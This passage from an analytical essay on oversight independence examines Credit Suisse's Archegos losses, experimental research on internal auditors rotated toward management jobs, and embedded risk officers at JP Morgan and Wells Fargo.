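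The clearest example is the stress test, which both teams trusted more. In late August the second line insisted that Archegos should not add to its "already outsized" positions at the existing margins. The new head of the in-business unit then asked to judge Archegos by a milder test, "Bad Week", in which shares fell by 20% and 30% instead of 30% and 45%. He argued that the client's shares were easy to sell and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. The second line agreed, although the Prudential Regulation Authority found that the team kept running the severe test for its own reports. Even under the milder test, the projected loss on 1 September was nearly twice the limit.

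Two days later the junior credit analyst who covered Archegos for the second line emailed his supervisor about the in-business unit. His main complaint was that its experienced staff had gone, including everyone he trusted to "have a backbone" when a salesperson asked to let a client pay no margin. The unit, he wrote, was now "run by a salesperson learning the role" from other people. He concluded, "I don't consider PS Risk the best first line of defense function anymore." His supervisor agreed. When they pressed the unit again, its staff said they were making progress.

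A month later the same analyst asked for a temporary limit of $900 million on stress losses from Archegos. The British subsidiary that held the swaps accepted up to $400 million from a client with Archegos's credit rating, and the figure for Archegos had reached $799 million. The limit he requested was only $100 million below the one for clearing houses and major governments. One reason he gave was that a sudden increase in margin could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship". He was writing for his whole team, with his superiors copied in, so the argument may have been more theirs than his. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that risk staff in London had listed objections, but saw no evidence that these reached the senior managers who approved the request that evening.

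The bank had just created a committee to deal with clients of this kind, after another fund, Malachite, defaulted in March 2020 and cost the bank $214 million. The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, on 29 September, but set no deadline for ending the breaches. Members later described its discussions as "collegial", and one said the committee had no "teeth".

### The margin that the bank did not collect

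In January 2021 the second line lowered Archegos's credit rating but, in the same review, recommended raising its potential exposure limit from $20 million to $50 million. The bank's guidance for the new rating was a maximum of $10 million. The second line also doubled the stress-test limit to $500 million. The client's exposure soon exceeded these limits too, and on 9 February the second line told the in-business unit that Archegos should post about $1 billion more in initial margin.

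The new head objected. He did not want "people up the chain thinking" that Archegos had refused to cooperate, and wrote that asking for $1 billion was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank asked for $750 million and got $500 million, most of it from gains that Archegos had left at the bank.

On 10 February the bank's software engineers told the new head that Archegos would have to post $3 billion more if its swaps followed the dynamic rules that already governed its ordinary share account. Credit Suisse's special committee found no evidence that anyone passed this estimate to the second line. Staff there had asked the unit for the same comparison many times and could not recall getting an answer. The new head instead told his analyst to design gentler rules, under which Archegos would post about $1.3 billion more. He later explained that the client's other banks charged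 margins of 15% to 20% and that the offer had to be competitive.

The analyst drafted the gentler rules, but on 18 February he warned the new head that Archegos's other banks probably held the same shares, and that if they all raised their margin requirements at once, they could force Archegos to sell. He urged the new head to collect more margin soon. The new head answered only the point about margin, and later said he had not focused on the rest of the message.

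Archegos ignored the proposal for two weeks. On 8 March the new committee discussed the client again and heard that its swaps were worth $20 billion, four times those of the next largest client. The members decided to move it to dynamic margin within a couple of weeks. If there was no progress by the middle of the following week, the bank would ask for $250 million. That was less than a fifth of what the gentler rules required and a twelfth of the engineers' estimate. None of the attendees could later say how they arrived at the figure, and the bank never collected the money.

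Meanwhile, Archegos was withdrawing its gains. Between 11 and 19 March the bank paid it $2.4 billion, and staff in both lines approved every payment. The bank had no right to withhold the money, but the contract allowed it to demand more initial margin at three days' notice. The special committee saw no sign that anyone considered doing so that month. The business regarded such a demand as a "nuclear" option that might end the relationship.

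The shares began to fall sharply on 22 March. Two days later Archegos said it could not meet the next day's margin call of about $2.7 billion. Neither the head of the investment bank nor the group's chief risk officer could recall hearing of Archegos before that evening. Archegos defaulted on 26 March. Credit Suisse's loss was roughly 340 times the revenue of about $16 million it had earned from Archegos in 2020.

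### Did the new head's background cause the loss?

Several of the concessions that exposed the bank came before the appointment, and the second line took part in nearly all of them.

| Date | Concession to Archegos | First line | Second line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2017 | Dropped a surcharge for one-sided bets | Agreed | Agreed |
| Mid-2019 | Cut swap margin from an average of 20% to 7.5% | Approved | Approved |
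| February 2020 | *New head appointed* | | |
| September 2020 | Used a milder stress test | Proposed | Agreed |
| October 2020 | Raised a stress limit to $900 million for a time | Supported | Proposed and approved |
| February 2021 | Raised the potential exposure limit to $50 million | No stated role | Proposed and approved |
| February 2021 | Offered gentler rules than those for its share account | Decided | No sign that it was consulted |
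| March 2021 | Paid out $2.4 billion | Approved | Approved |

The 2019 margin cut did the most lasting damage, because Archegos responded by moving its bets on rising prices into swaps. The new head of the risk unit was still Archegos's salesman then, but according to the special committee, Archegos negotiated the cut with members of the unit under his predecessor. The cut was also easier to defend at the time, because the swaps still offset Archegos's other holdings and its total margin was almost three times its projected loss in the severe test. Archegos had also agreed to pay more margin on any holding that became large compared with daily trading in that share. Under both heads, the unit failed to set up a way to track this and never charged the extra margin.

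The unit had been lenient with Archegos before the new head took charge. When Archegos's bets became too one-sided in late 2017, the unit waived the breach and let it continue into the following spring. One could still argue that the terms became dangerous only in 2020, and that the new head, by then in charge, should have reversed them. A career risk manager might have been firmer, but the unit's record under his predecessor gives little reason to be confident of that.

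The new head's background explains the second line's behaviour even less well. The second line had a separate reporting line and, unlike its counterpart at HBOS, a veto, but it still gave way. One reason is that the bank had cut its staff too. Of the 94 managing directors in the risk function in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021, and the bank filled most of the gaps by promoting from within. The remaining staff could not see Archegos's individual positions on their main system and had to ask the in-business unit to run special tests, so they depended on the people they were checking.

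Pressure to support the business may also have come from the top of the risk function. Natarajan and Halftermeyer reported that the bank's head of risk and compliance had told managers to consider strategic business priorities as well as defending its capital. Newcomers could be lenient too. The senior risk officer who approved the higher limits had joined the bank only in May 2020.

The analyst in the in-business unit also came from the business. He had moved from client services in 2015, where Archegos was not among his clients. He pushed for tougher margin terms in 2020, warned of a forced sale, and in March 2021 told a trader not to renew $13 billion of Archegos's swaps, which colleagues then renewed by mistake. Two people are too few to prove anything, and a junior analyst who suggests tougher terms does not have to put them to the client. But the difference between the two suggests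 that a past relationship with this client and no experience in risk mattered more than having worked in the business.

Credit Suisse's special committee put more weight on the new head's lack of experience. It said that business managers can move into risk successfully, but that a marketing job was unlikely to have taught the skills this post required. Inexperience may explain why he did not grasp how dangerous the positions were. It does not explain why the second line apparently never received the $3 billion estimate, since passing on a number takes no expertise, or why he refused to renegotiate old trades on the grounds that Archegos would see this as "re-trading" the deal. In both cases he seems to have thought like the client's salesman, though a risk manager who answered to the heads of a business eager for revenue might have done the same.

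His own reporting line is difficult to assess because hardly anyone was supervising him. Both co-heads of Prime Services said they were not responsible for the American swaps business, and its quarterly risk meetings had stopped in 2020. The special committee found no sign that he raised the breaches with either co-head before the default. There is also no evidence of which job he hoped for next, so this case can't test the next-job incentive.

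Other banks also lost money on Archegos, including Nomura (about $2.9 billion) and Morgan Stanley (about $1 billion), but Credit Suisse's loss was more than half of the total. In October 2020, Archegos had told the second line that Credit Suisse was its only bank that neither used dynamic margin for its swaps nor set margin on its swaps and shares together. Credit Suisse had the necessary system from September 2020 but moved only four clients to dynamic margin before the default. After the default, it moved 195 in 90 days. The new head shares the blame for this delay, since the bank added Archegos to the list of clients to be moved only in February 2021. He said that Archegos preferred to deal with one change at a time.

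The appointment therefore probably made a bad situation worse. It left the job of demanding more margin to someone who was reluctant to upset the client, and it left the second line without an important figure. But the second line already had enough information to insist on more margin without him. It knew that Archegos was far over its limits, that other banks charged it more, and that those banks probably held the same shares.

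### Penalties and reforms

The regulators published their conclusions in July 2023, a month after UBS completed its takeover of Credit Suisse. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined two British subsidiaries £87 million, reduced from £124 million because they settled early. The subsidiaries had borne $5.1 billion of the loss. The regulator found that the first line had no clear culture of owning its risks and that the in-business unit had failed to challenge the business effectively. It also found that the second line in London had taken too little responsibility for swaps that colleagues in New York arranged and recorded in the British companies. It said someone should have challenged the claim that asking Archegos for $1 billion would drive it away.

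The notice lists more than twenty failings, but not the new head's sales background. This omission is only weak evidence that the background didn't matter, because the regulator was judging the two companies, not individuals. The US Federal Reserve fined UBS $268.5 million over Credit Suisse's failure to manage the risk from Archegos. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, concluded that Credit Suisse had seriously and systematically violated financial market law.

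Credit Suisse had dismissed nine people by July 2021 and imposed penalties of about $70 million. The special committee recommended hiring experienced risk managers, but did not propose a ban on recruiting them from the business. Other changes made it harder to ignore or overrule the second line. Large breaches of the potential exposure limit that lasted more than five days would go to the executive board and then to the board's risk committee. If the business appealed against a risk decision to a more senior risk manager, the risk committee's chair would have to be told.

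The takeover left less than two years to see whether these reforms worked, and the bank's previous attempt is not encouraging. After the Malachite loss, it had drawn up a programme to catch early signs of default, but according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, internal auditors later found that staff had marked some actions as complete too soon and that others did not work.

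## Internal audit as a training ground for managers

Internal audit provides better evidence of how much the next-job incentive matters on its own, which neither the HBOS nor the Credit Suisse case shows. Many companies use internal audit as a management training ground, a temporary posting for people they intend to promote. Researchers can therefore compare auditors who expect to become managers with auditors who expect to stay.

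### How the posting works

Eller (2014) describes two forms of this practice in *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management*. Some companies hire people into internal audit with the promise of a management job afterwards. Others move existing managers into audit posts for three to five years, then return them to the business at a higher level. Only the second group comes from the business, but both groups have an incentive tied to their next job.

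Some companies fill even the top audit post by rotation. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* (2013) reports the IIA's finding that a substantial number of heads of internal audit come from programmes for promising employees. These programmes move finance staff into the post for three to five years and then back to finance. While in the post, they have to audit the work of the chief financial officer, who used to be their boss and may be again.

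Companies use internal audit to train future managers because the work takes them into many departments, teaches them how controls operate and lets senior managers judge their talent. Eller also cites experimental evidence that the prospect of promotion makes audit jobs more attractive to experienced candidates. Protiviti, a consulting firm, lists "championing rotational and similar programs" among the habits of leading internal audit departments.

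Estimates of how common the practice is vary widely. *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training Ground* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) puts it at over half of companies with an internal audit department. The surveys that Eller collected range from 23% of respondents to 65% among Fortune 1000 companies. The estimates probably vary partly because the surveys covered companies of different sizes and counted different things. Of the auditors Eller surveyed, 78% said that colleagues at their organisation had moved into management, but on average they thought that only 28% of their department was being prepared for such a move. Promotion out of internal audit is therefore common even where most staff are not being prepared for it.

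Richard Chambers, then president of the IIA, described the resulting dilemma in a 2012 blog post that Eller quotes. An auditor who will leave for a business unit in a year has just found serious problems while auditing the unit he would most like to join, and he has to decide whether to report them.

### The effect of an expected promotion

Rose, Rose and Norman (2013), in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*, tested this kind of conflict on 74 internal auditors. The participants considered a case in which management favoured an aggressive policy on when to count sales as income (revenue recognition). They were more likely to side with management if the auditors in the case could expect senior management posts than if the company did not use internal audit as a training ground.

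The experiment also varied the power of the audit committee, the board committee that oversees the accounts and the auditors. Surprisingly, giving the committee more power made participants even less objective. Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, explain that this power was control over the auditors' promotion to senior management, which may account for the result. An auditor who wants a management job then has to please the board as well as executives, and may assume that directors like good results as much as executives do.

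Hoos and colleagues ran an experiment with 79 experienced internal auditors from the gaming industry. Participants considered a case in which management wanted to make a major investment and the audit committee disagreed. They rated the risks and then made a recommendation. The researchers varied whether the internal audit department was a training ground for managers and whether the auditors reported to management or to the audit committee.

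In departments used as a training ground, auditors who reported to management rated the risks more in line with management's wishes than those who reported to the committee. In other departments, the reporting line made no significant difference to the risk ratings. This suggests that a reporting line to the board protects against the next-job incentive. However, auditors in a training ground also recommended the investment more favourably, as management wanted, and auditors unexpectedly gave more favourable recommendations to the committee than to management. A committee that read only the recommendation would therefore have gained no protection from the change in reporting line.

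Eller's experiment involved fraud, which is more serious than a disputed judgement. The 156 participants read about a senior internal auditor who discovers that the chief financial officer has probably been recording ordinary expenses as long-term assets, which makes profits look higher. Nobody else has noticed in three years, and company rules require the auditor to tell the head of internal audit. Eller randomly assigned participants to versions in which the auditor was either about to move into senior management after a training posting or planning to stay in internal audit indefinitely. The fraud raised net income by either 1% or 30%.

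Participants put the chance that the auditor would report the fraud at 90% on average if he was staying and 78% if he was leaving for management. For the large fraud alone, the figures were 91% and 76%. The size of the fraud did not significantly change these estimates, but participants thought reporting the large fraud was more urgent than reporting the small one only when the auditor was staying.

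Eller asked what a fictional auditor would do because people tend to give flattering answers about themselves, but this means the results partly measure what internal auditors think of ambitious colleagues. Their opinion is at least well informed, since nearly half of the participants were heads of internal audit, the people who would receive such a report.

Not every experiment has found an effect. Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, asked experienced internal auditors in the United States and India to assess the risk of fraud and control failures. The assessments of career auditors and auditors on a temporary posting did not differ significantly, whether the auditors reported to the audit committee chair or to the chief financial officer. Chacko had expected the career auditors to be more cautious.

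The task may explain this. In the other three experiments, a senior executive had a clear stake in the answer. An ambitious auditor may have less to gain from skewing a rating of fraud and control risk in either direction. If so, an expected promotion makes auditors lenient mainly when they know which answer their future colleagues want, and has little effect on their routine work.

The effect may also depend on who owns the company. In Mexico, internal auditors in training-ground departments showed less objective judgement than other internal auditors only in companies that no family controlled. A controlling family has its own money at risk and may want honest reports, so an auditor there may gain little by flattering the managers.

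| Experiment | Participants | Judgement | Effect of an expected management job | Effect of a stronger link to the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rose and colleagues | 74 internal auditors | Whether to resist aggressive accounting | More likely to side with management | Less objective still |
| Hoos and colleagues | 79 internal auditors in the gaming industry | Risks and merits of an investment | More favourable recommendations | Risk ratings less influenced by management, but more favourable recommendations |
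| Eller | 156 internal auditors | Chance that a colleague reports fraud | 78%, against 90% for a career auditor | Not tested |
| Chacko | Experienced internal auditors in the United States and India | Risk of fraud and control failure | No significant difference | Did not change this result |

### Self-deception or calculation

In a *Discussion* of the article by Rose and colleagues, Koonce (2013) questioned whether the case used in the first of these experiments captured how companies really work, whether an experiment was a suitable method, whether the researchers should have predicted an interaction, and whether they had relied on the right theory.

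There is a good argument for expecting an interaction here, meaning that the board's effect would depend on whether an auditor hopes for promotion. If the board's power consists of control over promotions, it should influence only auditors who want one, because career auditors have nothing to gain from it. This objection affects how to interpret the surprising result about the board, but the difference between auditors who expected promotion and those who did not would remain.

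The doubts about realism and method apply to all these experiments. An auditor who spends a few minutes on an invented company risks nothing by being brave, so the size of the effect in a real department could be quite different. But experiments separate the effect of expecting a promotion from the character of the people who seek one. Eller assigned participants at random, so differences in character between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap between 90% and 78%.

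Eller describes a disagreement over theory. Rose and colleagues attributed their result to motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion that suits them without realising it. Koonce argued that ordinary economic incentives could produce the same result, because an auditor might see that the accounting is wrong but decide that they had too much to lose by saying so. In terms of the three stages, motivated reasoning makes an auditor less likely to notice a flaw, while economic incentives make the auditor less likely to raise it.

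Penalising silence or protecting those who speak up could persuade an auditor who is staying silent out of self-interest, but would do little for one who sincerely believes the accounts are sound. That auditor's judgement needs to be checked by someone with no promotion at stake.

Eller tried to distinguish between the two explanations by asking participants how far the auditor was responsible for reporting the fraud. They thought he had a strong responsibility whether or not he was about to be promoted, so the prospect of promotion had not weakened their sense of duty. Eller concluded that this favours calculation. But an auditor who calculates should also expect to lose more by reporting when a promotion is at risk, and Eller found no such difference for the large fraud. The question is still open, and both explanations could hold in the same department.

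### What company records show

For *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality* (2015), Christ, Masli and colleagues interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two audit committee chairs, then tested what they had learned against company data. Companies that rotated staff through internal audit had significantly lower financial reporting quality, meaning less reliable accounts, than companies that did not.

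This does not prove that ambition was the cause. A training-ground department may do worse simply because its auditors leave after a few years and are replaced by less experienced ones. The HBOS inquiries also had to choose between inexperience and ambition as explanations. Companies also choose whether to use internal audit this way, and those that use it mainly to train managers may care less about control in general.

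Christ and colleagues found that several controls could reduce the harm: consistent leadership or supervision in the department, oversight by the audit committee, and oversight and direction by management. A stable leader could help by teaching newcomers or by insisting on findings that an ambitious junior would prefer to drop. Either way, the practical lesson for a company that wants to keep its training programme is to rotate the junior staff but keep an experienced leader in place.

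External auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's published accounts, seem to worry more about internal auditors' ambition than their inexperience. They can do less work themselves if they rely on what internal auditors have done. Messier and colleagues found that external auditors charged higher fees to companies that used internal audit as a training ground. In a separate experiment, external auditors rated internal auditors in such departments as less objective but no less competent. The higher fees are a real cost to the company, but they reflect the department's reputation, and external auditors may be wrong about how its staff behave.

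### When managers listen more

The practice also makes managers more likely to act on what auditors find. Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2018), in *The Value to Management of Using the Internal Audit Function*, surveyed 355 heads of internal audit, who thought senior managers were more likely to use recommendations from auditors on a training posting than from other auditors. Two experiments, one with 147 executives and one with 47 people recruited online, confirmed this. The main reason was that managers thought these auditors had more natural ability.

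If Eller's figures applied to ordinary findings, a career auditor would report 90 of every 100 problems and a future manager would report 78. To make up the difference, managers would have to act on the future manager's reports about 15% more often. That seems possible for a slow invoicing process or a badly designed approval form. It seems much less likely when the finding concerns the managers' own misconduct, since respecting an auditor's ability gives them no reason to welcome evidence against themselves.

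Better relations with the business are another possible benefit. *Factors enhancing the internal auditing function's ability to add value to the auditees* (D'Onza, Sarens and Betti, 2016) surveyed 78 heads of internal audit in Italy. Those whose departments served as a training ground reported more open and cooperative relationships with the units they audited. But the heads were rating their own departments' relationships, and the study did not survey the audited units. Relations can also be good because the auditors ask easy questions.

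Even so, Burt (2014) found in an experiment that employees were more willing to tell an internal auditor than an external one about weaknesses in controls, and that the gap was larger for more severe weaknesses. Being a colleague helps an auditor hear about problems, regardless of how it affects the auditor's willingness to report them.

### Pressure on heads of internal audit

Auditors can come under pressure even if they don't want a management job. FM magazine's *"Pervasive" pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* (2015) describes a survey of 494 heads of internal audit in North America, taken from a report by Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg for the IIA's research foundation. In the survey, 55% said that someone had told them at least once to leave out or change an important finding, and 49% said that someone had directed them not to audit a high-risk area. In addition,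 32% said that an executive had wanted an audit of a low-risk area to investigate or punish somebody else.

Some executives threatened to dismiss the head of internal audit. In other cases the department lost staff or part of its budget, and its head took the cuts as a warning. However, the survey figures cover only requests and do not show how many auditors gave in. Some disputes ended after the two sides talked. At a large American retailer, the IT director wanted key findings removed from a report on serious technical failings, but the head of internal audit was confident in the evidence and the findings stayed in.

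Some respondents said that after a change of leadership, "previously unacceptable behaviours became acceptable". This resembles normalised deviance, except that the standard shifted quickly when new executives arrived rather than through a long series of harmless breaches.

Auditors may also judge failings at the top more leniently without being asked to. *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (the 2018 experiment) compared a poor "tone at the top", meaning senior managers' own attitude to honesty and control, with a fault in a single process. Internal auditors were less likely to classify the poor tone as a material weakness, the category for the most serious control failures. One would expect them to treat it at least as severely, because it can affect the whole company. However, a poor tone is harder to document than a missing signature, which may explain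 some of the difference.

Pay can also affect whether auditors report problems. Eller describes an experiment by Schneider, published in 2003, in which more internal auditors chose not to report a breach of accounting rules when their bonus depended on the share price than when they had fixed pay or a bonus based on earnings. Merely owning shares had no effect. In a 2009 survey that Eller also cites, 89% of heads of internal audit had share-based pay or bonuses linked to the company's results. A company that abolished its training programme could therefore still give its career auditors a financial reason not to report problems.

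### Loyalty to the employer

The argument about homegrown staff depends partly on whether loyalty makes reviewers lenient, as it seems to among external auditors. *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* reports a study of 252 practising auditors. Those who identified more with a client were more likely to accept the client's preferred position, while those who had more experience or identified more with their profession were less likely to accept it.

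In-house internal auditors work for the company they audit, but Commerford, Mullis and Stefaniak (2023), in *Management's Reporting Motives and the Leniency of Auditors' Internal Control Evaluations*, did not find them more lenient than external auditors. The study also included internal auditors from outside firms. External auditors were more lenient when management's motives seemed less selfish, but there was no evidence that these motives affected in-house auditors. Outsourced internal auditors identified with the company about as much as in-house ones did, but on average judged its controls more leniently.

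One possible reason is that an outside firm can lose the contract. In-house auditors may also side with the company without siding with its managers, a distinction that Packer's model of loyal dissent relies on. However, Eller cites a 2004 experiment by Ahlawat and Lowe in which in-house and outsourced internal auditors both favoured their client's side, but the outsourced ones did so less. Commerford and colleagues studied auditors in the jobs they already held, so differences between the people who choose each job could also have affected their result.

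Loyal auditors' judgments may depend on what they are thinking about at the time. Burt and Libby (2021), in *Organizational identity, professional identity salience and internal auditors' assessments*, made some internal auditors more conscious of their profession's expectations. This led to more severe assessments among those who identified strongly with their employer than among those who did not. Reminding auditors of their professional duties is inexpensive and seems to work on those whose loyalty causes concern, but it is unclear whether the effect lasts after the experiment.

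Loyalty may also change what auditors experience as a conflict. *An Examination of Factors Related to Internal Auditors' Organizational-Professional Conflict* reports a survey of 1,288 internal auditors, in which those who identified more with their employer felt less conflict between its demands and those of their profession. This may be because their employers respect auditors, or because they have stopped noticing when the demands differ. One auditor, interviewed by Roussy in Canada and quoted by Eller, had noticed the conflict but was untroubled by it, saying that where something could improve the organisation, "we'll stick our neck out and that's it; too bad for independence!"

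### The auditor's next job and previous job

Most of this research examines where auditors go next and tells us much less about where they came from. An auditor may or may not have come from the business being audited, and may or may not be headed for a management job, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Expects to stay in internal audit | Expects a management job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Came from outside the business | Career auditor | Trainee hired for later promotion |
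| Came from the business | Former manager who has moved for good | Manager on a temporary posting |

The experiments by Rose, Hoos, Eller and their colleagues compared the two columns but not the two rows. The definitions of a training-ground auditor used by Chacko and by Messier and colleagues cover both outside hires and people transferred from the business, so neither study isolates the effect of having come from the business. Dawson at HBOS belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, and the former salesman at Credit Suisse belongs somewhere in the bottom row. The experiments give some reason to worry about Dawson's hopes of promotion, but they cannot show that a former manager who has moved to oversight permanently will be more lenient than a career auditor.

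Professional guidance treats an auditor's origin as a risk. A 2025 column in Internal Auditor, the profession's magazine, warns that auditors may become lenient or complacent with long-time colleagues and lose objectivity when they audit their own previous work. The IIA's one-year gap before auditors check their former activities addresses the second risk. Both warnings are plausible, but that doesn't show how often either problem occurs.

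A suitable experiment would be easy to run by adding one sentence to Eller's case, telling half the participants that the auditor had spent five years in the chief financial officer's department. If the expected next job were the same for both groups, any difference in their answers would be due to the past connection. A company starting an internal audit team from scratch, as some proposals would have AI labs do, could also provide evidence. It could record each auditor's previous job and intended next job, and later compare how many serious findings each group raised and how many proved correct.

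### Safeguards for temporary heads

According to FM magazine, the IIA advised in 2013 that audit committees help choose and evaluate rotating heads of internal audit, and look especially closely at audits of the area the head came from and expects to rejoin. The IIA also advised that the head report to someone outside that area if possible, and that the posting last at least five years, on terms that discourage a return to the same department.

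Many companies fell short of the advice on reporting lines. In an IIA survey of 554 internal audit managers in North America that spring, 73% said their head of internal audit reported functionally to the audit committee, which normally means on the substance of the work. For administrative matters, 37% of heads reported to the chief financial officer and 33% to the chief executive. A head on loan from finance who reports to the chief financial officer has the same boss before, during and possibly after the posting. Chambers preferred heads to report to the chief executive, because otherwise they audit their own boss's area.

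The company data from Christ and colleagues and the risk ratings in the experiment by Hoos and colleagues support a strong role for the audit committee, but the results of Rose and colleagues suggest a limit. The committee can help choose the head of internal audit and judge the work, but it may weaken the objectivity it is trying to protect if it also controls the head's promotion into management.

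## Risk managers placed inside business units

Many banks keep risk managers permanently inside their business units, whereas internal auditors only visit. These in-business risk units, like the one at Credit Suisse, belong to the first line. Their staff hear about decisions early but report to a boss who usually wants those decisions to go ahead.

### The case for closeness

The best argument for placing risk managers inside business units is that they can learn of new risks soon enough to act. Kaplan and Mikes (2012), in *Managing Risks*, argue that the right distance between reviewers and the business depends on how quickly the risks change. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA division, most risks come from known laws of nature and change slowly, so a board of independent experts can keep up by meeting once or twice a year. A single deal or market movement can transform an investment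 bank's risks, and a reviewer who learns of it a month later can do little about it.

Kaplan and Mikes describe how JP Morgan's private bank, which manages money for wealthy clients, responded to this problem in 2007 by placing risk managers alongside its portfolio managers. The risk managers could ask "what if" questions about a trade before it happened. One of them, Gregoriy Zhikarev, gave the example of a portfolio manager who proposes three trades. The risk model shows that all three add to the same type of risk. Nine times out of ten, Zhikarev said, the portfolio manager says this was unintended, and the two redesign the trades together.

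This is one risk manager's anecdote, and the challenge it describes was easy to make. The portfolio managers had not meant to concentrate their risks, so they welcomed the warning. Challenging a manager who wants the concentrated position is a better test of a reviewer's independence.

Kaplan and Mikes warn that such risk managers may "go native", joining the inner circle of the unit's leaders and becoming "deal makers rather than deal questioners". As one safeguard, risk managers at the private bank reported both to the unit's executives and to a central risk function. Kaplan and Mikes hold the company's senior risk officer, and ultimately its chief executive, responsible for preventing the problem. That works only if the chief executive wants the business to face hard questions.

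Placing risk managers inside business units could also remedy the second line's shortage of business knowledge. In the Risk.net article *The three lines of defence*, senior risk managers privately admit that some second-line teams have too few people who have worked on a risk-taking desk. The business then accuses these teams of talking a different language. For *Blurred lines*, Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor interviewed 19 people in financial services, nine from the first line and ten from the second. They found that risk staff in the first line had trouble staying independent, and that the knowledge gap between the two lines was part of the difficulty.

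### How risk managers gain influence

Risk managers can know the business well and still have little influence. *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (2015), by Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo, reports a five-year study of two British banks, given the pseudonyms Saxon and Anglo. The two banks' risk groups had similar formal standing, but Saxon's took part in important work across the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialism.

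The researchers explain influence partly by personal connections with decision-makers, but mainly by what they call toolmaking. Risk managers adopt tools, such as models and reports, and keep reshaping them as they work with other managers. A group gains influence when other people make decisions using tools that incorporate its expertise. Working close to the business probably helps, because a risk manager can see which decisions a tool needs to fit.

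Still, a risk manager can have influence without challenging the business. One could build a tool that everyone uses daily and never question the strategy it serves. The same distinction applies to auditors on temporary postings, whose advice managers use more.

### What promotion studies add

Research on internal promotion offers some support for choosing insiders. *Paying More to Get Less* (Bidwell, 2011) analysed seven years of personnel records from the American investment banking arm of a financial services company. Employees promoted into a job performed significantly better for the first two years than people hired into similar jobs from outside, and they were less likely to resign or be dismissed. The outside hires had more experience and education, and initially earned about 18% more.

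Bidwell's explanation is that much of what people need to know is specific to the firm, including its informal routines and how to work with particular colleagues. Outsiders have to learn this on the job. The same knowledge should help a reviewer notice problems, especially early in the job.

The result does not apply directly to oversight, though. Bidwell also found that employees who were promoted and transferred at the same time performed worse than other internal movers, and a sales manager promoted to run a risk department makes both changes at once. Such a person might still do better than an outside hire, but the general finding about promoted staff is a poor guide to the size of any advantage.

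Another difficulty is that companies commonly measure performance by a manager's rating. That may be a reasonable guide to an analyst's work, but a risk manager who reports to the head of a business could earn a good rating by being agreeable. Bidwell's study supports the claim that insiders know more than outsiders, but it does not show whether they object as readily.

### Wells Fargo's retail bank

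Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, kept risk managers close to the business on a much larger scale than JP Morgan's private bank did. Its managers believed that risk arises in the business and that people there should manage it. They thought this approach had helped the bank get through the 2008 crisis with relatively little damage. Each division had a group risk officer who reported to the division's head and had only a weaker, secondary reporting line (a "dotted line") to the central risk function.

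Wells Fargo's retail division, the Community Bank, had more than 6,000 branches and set its staff aggressive sales goals. Its leaders called these goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Under this pressure, employees sold customers products they did not need and sometimes opened accounts without their permission. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for such misconduct between January 2011 and March 2016.

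The main account of what went wrong at Wells Fargo is the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors. Their lawyers held 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors concluded that managers had misinformed the board, a finding that was in the board's interest. But they also criticised the board for centralising risk management too late and for being too patient with the head of the division, Carrie Tolstedt, who declined to be interviewed.

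Claudia Russ Anderson was the division's group risk officer from 2004 to August 2016, and reported to Tolstedt for most of that time. She had spent her career at the bank and its predecessors, but she did not come from branch sales. According to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, she started as a trainee in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1980. She worked in commercial lending and on troubled commercial loans before becoming a credit officer in the retail division.

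Unlike the risk directors at HBOS, Russ Anderson had years of experience with credit risk and held the same post for about twelve years. There is no sign that she was using it as a route to running a business. If something weakened her challenge to the business, her reporting line and long service are more likely causes than inexperience or hopes for her next job.

### What the risk officer built and what she left alone

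Russ Anderson's unit did useful work. From 2012 she oversaw a team that looked for sales misconduct, and the directors credit her with helping to improve the team's systems. The team ran a report card on sales quality, which tracked signs such as missing customer signatures and new accounts with no deposits. By the end of 2013 the division was using it to help set district managers' bonuses.

By the standard used in the study of Saxon and Anglo, this was real influence, because a risk team's tool had changed how the business paid people. Some figures also improved. The share of new accounts that customers paid money into fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016. Allegations and dismissals fell after 2013, although sales goals had also become less steep and newspaper coverage had drawn attention to the problem.

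The number of dismissals is an uncertain measure because it depends on how hard a bank looks for misconduct. For example, the team used one test to find staff who made new accounts appear to be in use. Its threshold was 99.99% in 2014 and 99.95% in 2015, so it flagged only the most extreme cases.

The sales goals stayed in place until autumn 2016. The directors found that Russ Anderson focused on detecting misconduct and telling managers it was unacceptable, but failed to press for changes to the practices that caused it. Witnesses said she was "running interference" for Tolstedt by filtering what other control staff learned. When the head of corporate security reported a worrying trend in 2012, she told him he was making the problem sound "so much worse than it is".

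The dismissal figures below show how this filtering may have worked. They come from the directors and from the *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. A settlement has since replaced the decision.

| Date | Who received the figure | Dismissals for sales misconduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
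| April 2014 | Senior managers' risk committee | 1,000 to 2,000 a year |
| Spring 2015 | The board's risk committee | 230, with no total for the division |
| May 2015 | OCC examiners | 30, then a further 160 |
| May 2016 | The board's audit committee | 1,327 in 2014 and 960 in 2015 |
| September 2016 | The full board | About 5,300 over five years |

The directors say that the 2015 report to the board's risk committee left out the total because Russ Anderson had disputed the investigators' data. But she and a colleague gave the presentation in April 2014 at which senior managers, including the chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, heard a figure close to the truth. So the second line knew the approximate scale of the problem a year before the board's committee received the misleading number.

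### The second line at Wells Fargo

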